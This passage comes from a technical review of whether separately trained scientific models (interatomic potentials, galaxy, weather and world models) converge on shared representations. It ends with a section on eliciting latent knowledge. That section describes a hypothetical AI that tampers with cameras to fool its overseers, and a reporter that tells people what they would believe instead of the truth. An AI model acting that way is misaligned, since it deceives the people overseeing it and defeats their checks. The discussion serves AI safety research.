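Chorna and colleagues, the Lausanne group, used a less strict method: they fitted the best linear map from one model's features to another's and measured the remaining error. In the two-dimensional example above, this method would show no difference between model A and model C, because a linear map can divide the first coordinate by four.

They compared four potentials that differ in almost everything:

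- MACE-MP-0b3, trained on 1.58 million structures, has rotational symmetry built in.
- PET-MAD learned approximate symmetry from rotated copies of its training data, which held only 96,000 structures.
- DPA-3.1, trained on 163 million structures, uses features that do not change when the structure rotates.
- UMA-S-1P1, trained on 569 million structures, combines several sets of weights in proportions that depend on the type of task.

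The test material was 258,561 atoms and their surroundings, from 9,461 structures in a varied collection that spans 85 elements as a whole. For each model, Chorna and colleagues subtracted the average from the features and rescaled them so that their total variance was 1. They set aside 1,000 atoms for testing and used all the others to fit a matrix *P* that turns model F's features **x** into an estimate of model G's features **y**. The reconstruction error is

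error(F→G) = √( (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖**y**ᵢ − *P***x**ᵢ‖² )

where the sum runs over the *n* test atoms. An error of 0 means that the map recovers G's features exactly. An error of 1 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time. Because the total variance is 1, the square of the error is the share of G's variance that the map fails to explain.

A single linear map cannot represent a curved relationship, such as the one between an oscillator's position and its energy, but many local linear maps can approximate it. Chorna and colleagues therefore also computed a local error. For each test atom, they found its nearest neighbours in model F, fitted a separate linear map to those neighbours, and used it to predict the atom's features in model G.

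Averaged over all pairs of models in both directions, the error was 0.66 for one map and 0.37 for local maps. Squaring these gives about 44% and 14% of the variance unexplained. (The true averages are slightly higher, because squaring an average gives less than averaging the squares.)

Whether 44% is a lot depends on what the other 56% contains. Unrelated features would give an error near 1, so the models clearly have something in common. But a map could explain part of the variance using only each atom's element. Reconstructing each model's features from the element alone would measure how large that part is.

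The low local error is even harder to interpret. An atom's nearest neighbours in one model are probably atoms of the same element in similar compounds, so averaging their representations in the other model may already predict that atom's representation well. If the variance within a typical neighbourhood were only 20% of the total, local maps that left 14% of the total unexplained would have captured less than a third of the variation they were fitted to. Dividing the error by the variance within each neighbourhood, instead of the variance of the whole dataset, would make the score easier to interpret.

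The errors also depend on which model is mapped onto which. MACE's features were the easiest to reconstruct from the other models' features, and DPA-3.1's were the hardest. PET-MAD was the best source, with an average error of 0.60, even though it had by far the smallest training set. Chorna and colleagues checked whether this was because the test atoms came from the same collection as PET-MAD's training data, but found a similar ranking on Alexandria crystals. PET-MAD may also be a better source because it gives the map more inputs, with 512 features per atom compared with between 128 and 240 for the others.

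### Which differences matter most

The most informative part of the study compares models that differ in fewer respects.

| Comparison | Error, one map | Variance unexplained | Error, local maps | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different potentials | 0.66 | 44% | 0.37 | 14% |
| The same potentials, at an earlier layer | 0.54 | 29% | 0.30 | 9% |
| MACE trained separately on four datasets | 0.31 | 10% | 0.12 | 1% |
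| One UMA network, from its OMat24 setting to its other settings | 0.49 | 24% | 0.34 | 12% |
| PET, from a model of energy to a model of electron levels | 0.68 | 46% | 0.39 | 15% |
| PET, from a model of electron levels to a model of energy | 0.56 | 31% | 0.28 | 8% |

When only size changed, the difference almost vanished. The small, medium and large versions of MACE-MP-0 reconstructed one another nearly perfectly. These are close relatives of the three MACE-MP-0 models in Li and Walsh's study, which had a neighbour overlap below 0.38. Both results can be true, because a linear map can undo stretching that changes which atoms are closest. (The rule isn't general. Among the MACE-OFF models for organic molecules, the smaller versions reconstructed the large one with an error of 0.48.)

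Training MACE models on different data made their representations less similar, but not by much. Two of the four datasets contain the same structures, labelled using two different approximations to the energy, PBE and a newer functional called r2SCAN. The models trained on these two datasets differed about as much as models trained on different structures. The choice of functional therefore affects the representation, which strengthens the suspicion that shared PBE labels account for some of the agreement among materials models.

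Changing what the model predicts had the largest effect. A sister model of PET-MAD has nearly the same design and the same training structures, but it predicts the electronic density of states, which is how many electron levels a material has at each energy. Mapping between the two models gave errors of 0.56 and 0.68, about as large as those between potentials that differ in design, data and training method. The density of states contains more information than the energy, and the model trained on it was the better source, but it still missed almost a third of the variance in PET-MAD's features.

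Chorna and colleagues are not surprised that the potentials differ, because the energy hardly constrains the features. In principle, a network could store the energy in its first feature and encode unrelated information about the structure in all the others. This agrees with a result from identifiability theory that when the last step is linear, the energy determines a single direction of the last layer. The constraint is even weaker for individual atoms, because the training data give only the total energy. A network can assign more of that total to a sodium atom and less to the chlorine atom beside it without changing any prediction.

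By this reasoning, the remaining features reflect the architecture, the training settings and chance. Chance is unlikely to play a large part, because the three sizes of MACE-MP-0 match so closely. The learned representation seems quite reproducible, up to a linear map, when the design, dataset and target are fixed, but it varies when they change.

The models also resembled one another more at an earlier layer, where each atom has finished collecting information from its surroundings, than at the last layer before the output, which is the most specialised. A researcher looking for shared physical concepts may have more success at the earlier layer.

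When Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned PET-MAD on a battery material in four different ways, all four versions kept features very close to the original's. The features of a model trained from scratch on the same material were further from the original's. A study of convergence should therefore count two potentials fine-tuned from the same model as one, because their similarity comes from their shared starting point.

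### Orb V3 and MACE

The studies of potentials contradict one another on one pair of models. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, the study of 59 models, MACE aligned strongly with the conservative Orb V3 models and weakly with the direct ones. Li and Walsh found almost no shared neighbours in either case. The two comparisons differ in at least four ways:

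| | 59-model study | Li and Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Small organic molecules (QM9) | Inorganic crystals |
| Unit of comparison | Whole molecule, averaged over its atoms | Single atom |
| Layer | Last hidden layer | Descriptors extracted by a different script for each type of model |
| Score | CKNNA on the original features | Neighbour overlap on anchor coordinates |

The conversion to anchor coordinates is a more plausible cause than the formula for the score. The conversion lowered neighbour overlap in general, it compresses an Orb model's 256 numbers more than a MACE model's 128, and the anchors came from a MACE model. The formula cannot be the main cause, because CKNNA counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models and is zero if the models share no neighbours. Two models could therefore hardly score near zero on neighbour overlap and high on CKNNA if both scores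 were computed on the same inputs and features.

Averaging over atoms could make two models look much more alike. Suppose each model represents an atom as the sum of a part set by its element and a part specific to that model and unrelated to the other's. Thousands of oxygen atoms all have the same element part, so the model-specific part determines which are closest, and the two models share hardly any neighbours. If the model-specific parts are independent from atom to atom, averaging over the roughly 18 atoms in a QM9 molecule shrinks them by a factor of about four, while the contribution of the elements stays the same. Molecules with the same formula then become neighbours in both models. This explanation fits Chorna and colleagues' maps of whole structures, which looked loosely alike only for plain averages.

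Orientation adds to this, because several atoms in a symmetrical crystal may have surroundings that are identical except for a rotation or reflection. All the MACE models give such atoms the same features, but Li and Walsh found that the Orb models never do, whatever numerical tolerance they used. An atom's nearest neighbours in MACE's feature space will therefore often be its symmetrical copies, which an Orb model may place far apart. The rotation penalty used to train the conservative Orb models applies to the energy, so the features can still change with orientation.

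Lack of built-in symmetry doesn't always prevent a match, though. PET-MAD also lacks it, yet its features were the best at reconstructing those of the other potentials. Chorna and colleagues suggest that PET's final layers remove the orientation-dependent parts of its features. If Orb V3 works the same way, two studies that took its features from different layers could find very different representations. But for the potentials in general, using an earlier layer reduced the unexplained variance only from 44% to 29%, which is too small a change to account for the difference between strong agreement and none.

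The choice of inputs probably also contributes. QM9's molecules are unlike anything these Orb models or MACE-MP-0 trained on, and the 59-model study found that potentials can agree on unfamiliar inputs because they all lack the same information. Crystals are familiar to both the Orb models and MACE-MP-0, and Steier's low score for MACE and Orb V2 also came from crystals.

Averaging combined with shared composition seems the most likely explanation, because it predicts both high agreement for molecules and low agreement for atoms without requiring a mistake in either study. But when Li and Walsh averaged over the atoms of their sodium oxide, the conservative Orb model was less similar to MACE-large than the direct one was (0.54 compared with 0.79), and the reaction vectors gave the same order (0.48 and 0.73). The 59-model study found the opposite order. These are only two examples in anchor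 coordinates, but they suggest that averaging is not the full explanation.

The disagreement also bears on whether better models converge. *Orb-v3* (2025) argues that its direct models match or exceed potentials with built-in physical constraints on several properties, including the vibrations of crystals, and that such constraints are therefore not strictly necessary. Li and Walsh report that rotating a crystal of barium cerate changes Orb V3's features, and that the model's predicted vibrations for this material are qualitatively wrong. If the *Orb-v3* claim holds for most materials, a model can be accurate while representing atoms quite differently from MACE. But the difference in representation is a sign of missing physics if barium cerate is typical.

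### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could resolve the conflict without training new models, because all the models are public. They could start from Li and Walsh's setup and change one element at a time until it matches that of the 59-model study. They would first drop the anchors and compute neighbour overlap from the original features, then average over the atoms of each crystal, then move to the last hidden layer, and finally replace the crystals with QM9 molecules. The main cause would be the change that makes the conservative Orb model resemble MACE. Since the causes may interact, it would be safer to run all sixteen combinations of the four choices, with the same number of inputs and neighbours each time.

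Two controls would make the result more useful. The first is to shuffle only among atoms of the same element or structures with the same formula. The second is to pass every crystal through Orb V3 in two random orientations and measure how many neighbours the two sets of features share. If that number is also close to zero, the low overlap with MACE mainly shows that Orb's features depend on orientation. Averaging each atom's features over many orientations would remove that dependence and reveal any agreement with MACE that it had hidden.

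## Comparisons of models of galaxies, fluids, weather and simulated worlds

Unlike two interatomic potentials, which take the same list of atoms as input, two astronomical models may take very different records of the same galaxy, such as a photograph and a spectrum (the galaxy's brightness at thousands of wavelengths). If a network trained on photographs and a network trained on spectra represent the same galaxies as similar, both must be responding to some property of the galaxies, even if it is only their colour.

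### One galaxy, several instruments

In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues (2025) matched galaxies across surveys by their position in the sky. They compared reference images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope, with images from another ground-based survey (Legacy), infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), and spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI).

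Four of the six model families were general image models that had learned from everyday photographs. AstroPT had learned only from astronomical data, and Specformer only from DESI spectra. The score was neighbour overlap, the share of nearest neighbours in common:

| Comparison | Galaxies | Overlap across 16 image models | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWST and HSC images | 1,670 | 5.4–7.2% | 0.4% |
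| Legacy and HSC images | 102,000 | 0.3–2.3% | 0.007% |
| DESI spectra and HSC images | 18,600 | 0.3–0.6% | 0.04% |

Duraphe and colleagues measured chance overlap by shuffling only the set of 18,600 galaxies. The other two values follow from that measurement, because chance overlap is inversely proportional to the number of galaxies.

The researchers also tested spectra from SDSS, an older survey that Specformer wasn't trained on, and got overlaps of 0.34–0.50%. They interpreted this as the typical overlap between spectra and images. But the SDSS test used only 2,320 galaxies, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.3%, barely below those scores. The DESI scores are also low, but they are roughly 7 to 14 times what chance would give, so they reflect real agreement.

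Overlap between instruments rose in 28 of 33 steps from one model to the next larger one in its family. If each step were an independent coin toss, the probability of at least 28 rises would be about 3 in 100,000, but the steps aren't independent. Duraphe and colleagues also compared models of neighbouring sizes within each family on the same images, and overlap rose in 14 of 18 steps. Three of the four decreases came at the same step in the ConvNeXtv2 family, one in each survey.

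A more serious limitation is that most of these scores don't compare independently trained networks. For JWST and Legacy, one network processed both photographs of each galaxy, so the score measures whether that network gives a galaxy the same neighbours when the camera changes. The within-family scores compare networks with the same training recipe. Only the comparison with spectra uses two separately developed networks, and its gains were tiny, for example from 0.31% for the smallest vision transformer (ViT) to 0.37% for the largest.

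### Physical properties as an answer key

In 2026, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues published a second version under the same title. It covers eleven model families and adds CKA, so that it can test the Aristotelian hypothesis (agreement on neighbours only) against the Platonic one. It also introduces three properties that astronomers already know how to estimate:

- Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, and it indicates distance.
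- Stellar mass is the total mass of the galaxy's stars.
- The specific star formation rate is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, divided by its stellar mass.

Comparing networks against known physical properties is a stronger test than comparing them only with each other, because the properties come from outside the networks. Two networks can agree because both sort galaxies by their apparent size in the image, or because both miss the same information, as the interatomic potentials did on unfamiliar molecules. When a property is known, researchers can check whether each network encodes it, whether the networks that encode it best are also the most alike, and whether removing it from their representations makes them less alike.

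Borrell and colleagues fitted linear probes to the networks' outputs for 45,000 galaxies without retraining the networks. On JWST images, the probes explained 58–81% of the variation in stellar mass, 29–57% in redshift, and 28–46% in star formation rate. Larger models generally did better. An appendix to the 2026 version reports no significant difference between models grouped by width, even though wider representations give a probe more numbers to work with.

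Models that encoded the physical properties better also had higher neighbour overlap, while CKA mostly showed no such relation, so Borrell and colleagues favour the Aristotelian hypothesis. This conclusion is weaker because CKA did correlate significantly with the probes' success in the comparison of image models with Specformer's spectra, which is the comparison between instruments that best fits the idea of convergence from different data.

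### What image models see in a galaxy

Several of the general image models learned from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs with no galaxy category. V-JEPA 2, trained on ImageNet and video, matched AstroPT on stellar mass in JWST images (81% compared with 80% for the largest versions). Such a model is very unlikely to have learned astrophysics, but it has learned to describe the brightness, colour, size and texture found in any picture.

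Those qualities are informative about galaxies, because massive galaxies tend to be bright and distant ones tend to look small and red. In the 2025 study, the researchers set the brightness scale for large batches of images together, so differences in brightness between galaxies survived the preprocessing. Astronomers usually estimate stellar mass by fitting models of starlight to a galaxy's brightness at several wavelengths. A probe that combines brightness and colour is therefore doing a rough version of this calculation.

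The agreement probably reflects how galaxies look. Because physics shapes their appearance, the agreement is relevant to astrophysics, but it doesn't show that any network represents what makes a galaxy red.

Survey selection is another confound. At great distances a telescope detects only luminous galaxies, which are usually massive, so mass and redshift rise together in a catalogue even if no physical process links them. Borrell and colleagues found that the probes' directions reflect such selection effects as well as real astrophysical correlations. Two networks could therefore share a direction for "distant and massive" that results as much from the telescope's limits as from real correlations in the universe.

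The appendix also describes a causal test. The researchers took seven ViT and ConvNeXtv2 models, which form 21 pairs, removed the directions that the three probes used, and scored the pairs again. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Score | Change after removing physics directions | Change after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | −21% (−9% to −28%) | None |
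| Neighbour overlap | −7% (−2% to −12%) | +7% (+2% to +12%) |

The drop in CKA is good evidence that these directions contribute to the agreement. The result for neighbour overlap is odd, because removing a few random directions out of hundreds should barely change any point's neighbours, and the control's range exactly mirrors the other range. The appendix doesn't explain this.

The control also leaves open whether CKA fell because the probes' directions encode physics. Those directions probably carry far more of the variation between galaxies than random ones do, and removing any direction with a lot of variation would lower CKA. A fairer control would remove other directions with as much variance as the probes' directions. Another useful test would compare each network with a list of simple measurements, such as brightness in three filters, apparent size and shape. If that list matched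 the networks as well as they match one another, a deeper common description wouldn't be needed to explain their similarity. Most of the similarity remained after the three directions were removed, so the networks share much that those directions don't capture.

### World models in simulated environments

A world model predicts how a scene will change, given the actions taken in it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built theirs from an image encoder, which they left unchanged, and a predictor. The encoder turns each frame into features. The predictor, a six-layer transformer, uses the features of recent frames and the actions to predict the features of the next frame.

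The five simulated environments involved navigation (PointMaze and Wall), pushing a block (PushT), handling rope, and handling loose grains. All the predictors had the same basic design and trained on the same environments, but they used different encoders. These were SigLIP (trained to match images with text), MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches), ResNet18 (an older convolutional classifier) and four sizes of DINOv2. Each predictor was trained to predict its own encoder's features, so the training targets differed too.

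Li and colleagues used the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2, which planned best overall, as a reference and measured its neighbour overlap with every other predictor. In most environments, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more like the reference over the first ten passes through the training data, while the ResNet predictor stayed far from it. The broad ordering was the same when SigLIP or MAE was the reference, and after up to 50 passes, although by then agreement no longer rose steadily.

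The predictors might have inherited their agreement from the encoders, which were already somewhat alike. Li and colleagues tested this and found that, after one pass, the predictors usually overlapped less with each other than the encoders did, but that this overlap often rose again by the tenth pass. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders, so training on prediction must have produced some of the agreement.

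The predictors may agree on little more than which frames belong to the same episode, as with simulation snapshots of the same molecule. Shuffling frames only within episodes would test this.

### Joining two predictors

Li and colleagues also stitched models together, which the barium titanate test did not do. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained small adapter networks to convert between them, and used the combined predictor to plan actions. Without stitching, the DINOv2 predictor succeeded in 100% of PointMaze trials and 90% of Wall trials. The corresponding rates were 100% and 86% for SigLIP, and 88% and 56% for MAE.

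| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

PointMaze may be too easy to reveal much, since even the ResNet model succeeded in 76% of trials. Wall is more informative. Li and colleagues attribute the failures when MAE supplied the first layers to its weaker planning, but MAE alone solved more than half of the Wall trials. Its first three layers evidently hold enough information for its own last three layers, and the adapter could not convert that information for the other models' layers. The same adapters worked fairly well in the opposite direction, so two networks can be compatible in only one direction.

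The summary measure overstates the results because it divides the stitched model's success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. DINOv2 joined to SigLIP scores 0.80 on Wall by this measure, although its success rate was more than a quarter lower than that of either model alone. A control with an untrained front half would show how much of the stitched model's success comes from the adapters.

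Agreement between models did not closely follow their planning ability. Li and colleagues report planning success instead of prediction error. Overall, the ResNet model was the worst planner and the least like the others. But on PointMaze it did slightly better than the three larger DINOv2 models (76% compared with 72–74%), which were the most similar to the reference. The encoder's family seems to explain agreement better than planning ability does. The researchers left ResNet out of the stitching because its features don't fit the predictor's usual input format, and this difference alone might make its predictor less similar to the others.

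### Fluid flow and other simulated dynamics

*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that family matters, this time in forecasters trained from scratch. The study used seven simulated systems that range from regular oscillation to chaos, including a double pendulum and a fluid's wake behind a cylinder, with the wake reduced to a few dominant patterns. Each network predicted the next states from a window of past ones. The researchers compared networks through their similarities to shared anchor points, as Li and Walsh did for atoms.

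Simple feedforward networks agreed with one another, as did recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step. Agreement across families was much weaker, even though all the networks learned from the same systems. Networks that forecast more accurately generally agreed more, but transformers forecast well and agreed only weakly with the other networks.

Echo-state networks did too, and they are the most informative case because their internal weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output. For these systems, then, a network can forecast accurately from a representation it never learned. Kucukahmetler and colleagues also caution that their comparison with the "true system" concerns the geometry of observed trajectories, so a good match would not mean a network had found the governing equations.

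### Three weather models

Modern weather models are closer to practical use than either set of simulations. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them: GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, but GraphCast passes messages between points on a mesh, while the other two are transformers. Each has an encoder, a stack of 16 to 48 processing blocks, and a decoder that turns the last block's output into weather maps.

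The researchers wanted to see what the forecast looked like partway through the network's stack of blocks. The decoder doesn't work directly on the outputs of earlier blocks, because the network changes its internal axes from block to block. So they fitted a linear transformation plus an offset to convert each block's output to the form the decoder takes as input, then decoded the result into a forecast map.

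All three models built their forecasts in a similar order, getting pressure patterns roughly right early and humidity late. Early blocks made broad corrections across whole weather systems, and later ones added detail such as fronts. Even with every block skipped, the encoder and decoder produced a recognisable forecast. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale flow, the changes they predicted correlated with the full model's at 0.82 for GraphCast and 0.61 for the other two.

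Temperature near the ground was the main exception. GraphCast had it almost right before the first block, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with about 0.45 for Aurora and ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues suggest that this is because GraphCast receives the amount of incoming sunlight as an input. If so, a choice about inputs changed how the network made its predictions, as context length did for the orbit models.

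They take these similarities as a hint of a universal representation of the atmosphere. The evidence is indirect because it compares decoded weather maps, and two networks can produce similar maps from very different internal numbers. Part of the order may also come from the method. The mappings are fitted to minimise squared error, and when an early block has not yet settled the details, a smooth average gives the lowest expected error. A better test would adapt Beylich and colleagues' technique to fit a mapping from GraphCast's internal numbers to the form that Aurora's decoder expects, then check whether that decoder produces a good forecast.

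*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) describes software for finding directions inside a single model that correspond to weather patterns, and presents these directions as hypotheses for further study. A causal test would change the model's internal values along one of these directions and check whether, for example, a forecast storm strengthens as expected. Success would show that the model uses that direction, but showing convergence would also require finding a corresponding direction in a separately trained model and getting the same effect there.

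### Size, skill and agreement

In these studies of galaxies and world models, the definition of a better model matters more than it did for language and vision models. Calibration matters less, because the studies rely mainly on neighbour overlap, whose chance level does not depend on the size of the network.

The evidence from galaxies that larger models agree more weakened as more results came in. In the 2026 results, overlap between instruments rose in 38 of 63 steps to a larger model, compared with 28 of 33 in 2025. For spectra and images, it rose in only 10 of 21 steps, no more often than expected by chance, and never exceeded 1.4%. Agreement did rise as models encoded more about redshift, mass and star formation.

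Even that relation fails in one family, DINOv3, whose smaller models learned to imitate a much larger teacher. On JWST images, the largest of these students encoded all three properties better than the smallest, but its average overlap with models from other families was 16%, compared with 23% for the smallest. Borrell and colleagues attribute this to larger students copying the teacher more faithfully, and overlap with the teacher did rise from 28% to 41%. But this doesn't explain why the teacher, which trained from scratch and encoded the physical properties best of all the DINOv3 models, had only 19% overlap with the other families, less than its smallest student.

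## Whether convergence would help people translate a superhuman model's concepts

Even if every capable model of crystals shared one representation, people would still have to work out which physical quantities its directions stand for, including some that physicists might never have thought of. AI safety researchers have studied the general version of this problem since 2021.

### A predictor that knows more than its overseers

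Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of these actions may tamper with the cameras, so that the recordings look fine while something terrible happens out of view. To predict the recordings correctly, the model has to represent the tampering in some form, but it outputs only the predicted recordings. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting such a model to report what else it represents.

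*Core assumptions of ELK* retells the usual example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The SmartVault carries out plans that are too complicated for people to follow. After one of these plans, the camera may show what looks like the diamond but is a fake.

One remedy is to train a reporter, a second program that reads the model's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for ordinary cases. But a reporter that works out what a person watching the camera would believe would do as well in this training as one that translates what the model represents about the diamond. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, and in those cases people would supply the wrong answer.

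The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano mentions a milder form of the problem, in which a video model infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. He argues that eliciting knowledge even in such straightforward cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely.

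### The hopeful argument

If separately trained models converge, people might be able to do the translation once and reuse it. This argument needs three premises:

1. Capable models of the same system converge on the same representation.
2. That representation includes the things that human concepts track.
3. A map from the representation to human concepts, learned on weaker models or familiar cases, still works for stronger models and new cases.

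People could then learn the map where they can check it and rely on it where they can't.

The evidence for convergence is mixed, and it concerns average similarity across whole representations. ELK usually concerns one fact, such as whether the diamond is there. If that fact accounts for 1% of the variation in a representation, two models could represent it in entirely different ways and still have a CKA close to 1. The argument therefore works only if models converge on the particular concept that someone wants to translate, which similarity scores don't measure.

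### Agreement with people

Some evidence suggests that networks learn human concepts without being shown them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. The interatomic potentials that arranged the elements by column of the periodic table are a similar case from chemistry.

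A probe can only find concepts that people already have, because somebody has to label the examples. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls human knowledge H and machine knowledge M. Probing explores their overlap. The difficult part of translation is M − H, the machine knowledge that people lack, and success in the overlap is weak evidence about it.

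Agreement among models doesn't show that their concepts overlap much with human ones, either. Models can agree because they all lack the same information, as the potentials did on unfamiliar molecules. They can also agree on something real that people have never had a reason to notice.

*Reality and Practice* draws on Wittgenstein's later work to suggest that vision and language models converge on the ways people sort and describe things, because human practice connects their images to their words. If that is right, these models share human concepts because their data already contained them, and the second premise would be safe for them. It would be doubtful for a potential that learned from quantum-mechanical energies, because it had no such data. The explanation is most needed for models that surpass human practice, but it would not cover what they learned beyond that practice, since they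 can't have learned it from there.

Even a perfect match between a model's geometry and a person's similarity judgements would not settle what the model's states represent. Landau and Keren recommend looking at how the network uses those states. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that what an internal state represents depends on how it contributes to the system's successful behaviour, including how later parts of the system respond to it. So a researcher who thinks a direction encodes coordination number should change the activations along it and check whether the predicted energy changes as it would for a real change in coordination.

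### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be expressible in another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about the rest of the world.
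- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The bias of a coin mediates between two batches of tosses in this way.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. Two small patches in a picture of a bicycle both reveal the bicycle's colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, which can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

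No weaker condition on Alice's latent would give the same guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, seeing it again adds no information about X₂. Alice's latent would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determined it. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

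The theorem also tolerates errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose Bob's latent mediates up to an error of *ε*_med, and each part of the world leaves at most *ε*_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red

In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because they are independent once it is known. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

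### Temperature as a test case

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and regions far enough apart are nearly independent apart from the temperature they share. They offer this as an intuitive argument and don't calculate the errors.

A rough calculation supports part of it. Suppose two regions of a monatomic gas at 300 K each contain 10¹² atoms, which at ordinary pressure fill a cube about 0.03 mm wide. The speeds of the atoms in either region fix the temperature to within about 0.00025 K. If Alice reads the temperature of one region to the nearest 0.1 K, the other region determines her reading unless the temperature is very close to the boundary between two readings. This exception leaves about 0.01 bits of uncertainty on average. So any model whose latents account for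 everything the two regions have in common must determine Alice's reading to within about 0.02 bits, however strange its concepts are.

The reading does not satisfy mediation, though, because the regions also agree on the next few decimal places, about 6 bits of shared information that the reading leaves out. The exact temperature does mediate in an ideal gas, but no region determines it exactly. No single level of rounding therefore makes both the redundancy error and the mediation error small. This doesn't matter for translation into Alice's terms, because the bound requires only that her latent satisfy redundancy and Bob's satisfy mediation.

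For the theorem to guarantee that people can express a superhuman model's concept, the model has to take Alice's place and people have to take Bob's. People's concepts would then have to explain everything that the two parts of the world have in common, and people would have to predict those parts as well as the model does. If the model is superhuman about those parts, people can't meet the second condition. The theorem therefore gives more assurance that old concepts survive inside a better model, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity, than that people can express new ones.

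Many useful quantities are also not redundant. For example, the gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels can depend on the whole molecule, so it may not be possible to infer it from separate fragments.

And the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. For the oscillator, let X₁ be its state now and X₂ its state a second later. Each determines the other, so the complete state is a natural latent, whether a model stores it as position and momentum or as energy and phase. The theorem implies that each encoding can be translated into the other, but it doesn't give the formula or guarantee that the formula is simple. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

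### Several maps that fit equally well

Finding the right map can be impossible without examples for which someone knows both the model's internal numbers and the correct human description.

A pendulum that swings symmetrically behaves identically in a mirror. Suppose a researcher knows that a model stores the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, but not which sign means "right". Reversing both signs preserves every distance, every neighbour list and the law of motion, so the researcher cannot work out which sign is which from any amount of unpaired data. Matching the model's stored values to a single observation of the pendulum on the right would settle the question.

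The unit oscillator is a worse case. Its position *q* changes at the rate *p*, and its momentum *p* changes at the rate −*q*. If we define *Q* = *p* and *P* = −*q*, then *Q* changes at the rate *P* and *P* at the rate −*Q*, so the law of motion is the same. This substitution rotates the plane by a quarter turn, so it preserves all distances, and if the data cover each cycle evenly, it also preserves the statistics. A researcher who compared only distances, statistics and motion could therefore label momentum as position and never see an error. Rotating by any other angle preserves the same properties, so infinitely many maps would pass this comparison.

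If all that two representations share is neighbour lists, even more maps fit.

Producing paired examples for two networks takes almost no effort, because a researcher can give both networks the same crystals. Studies that mapped one interatomic potential onto another did this, with or without anchors. Each pair between a network and a person requires a measurement or a judgement, and nobody can supply a pair for a concept that no person has.

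### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Real data are rarely as symmetrical as an oscillator, and their irregularities can be enough to identify the right map. The best evidence comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without being given both models' embeddings of any passage.

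Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each model, computed from different passages. It sends both kinds through a shared space, and it trains the translation to meet four requirements:

1. Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. The same goes for the two models' embeddings inside the shared space.
2. Sending an embedding into the shared space and back to its own model's space should reproduce it.
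3. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should also reproduce it.
4. Translation should preserve the inner product of every pair of embeddings.

The last requirement depends on the models having similar geometry. When the researchers left that requirement out for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

To score a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the translated embedding lay closer to the target model's own embedding of the same passage than to its embedding of any other passage in the test batch. The first three rows cover pairs of models built on different base networks, and the last two involve CLIP, which learned from images as well as text:

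| Test passages | Passages to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
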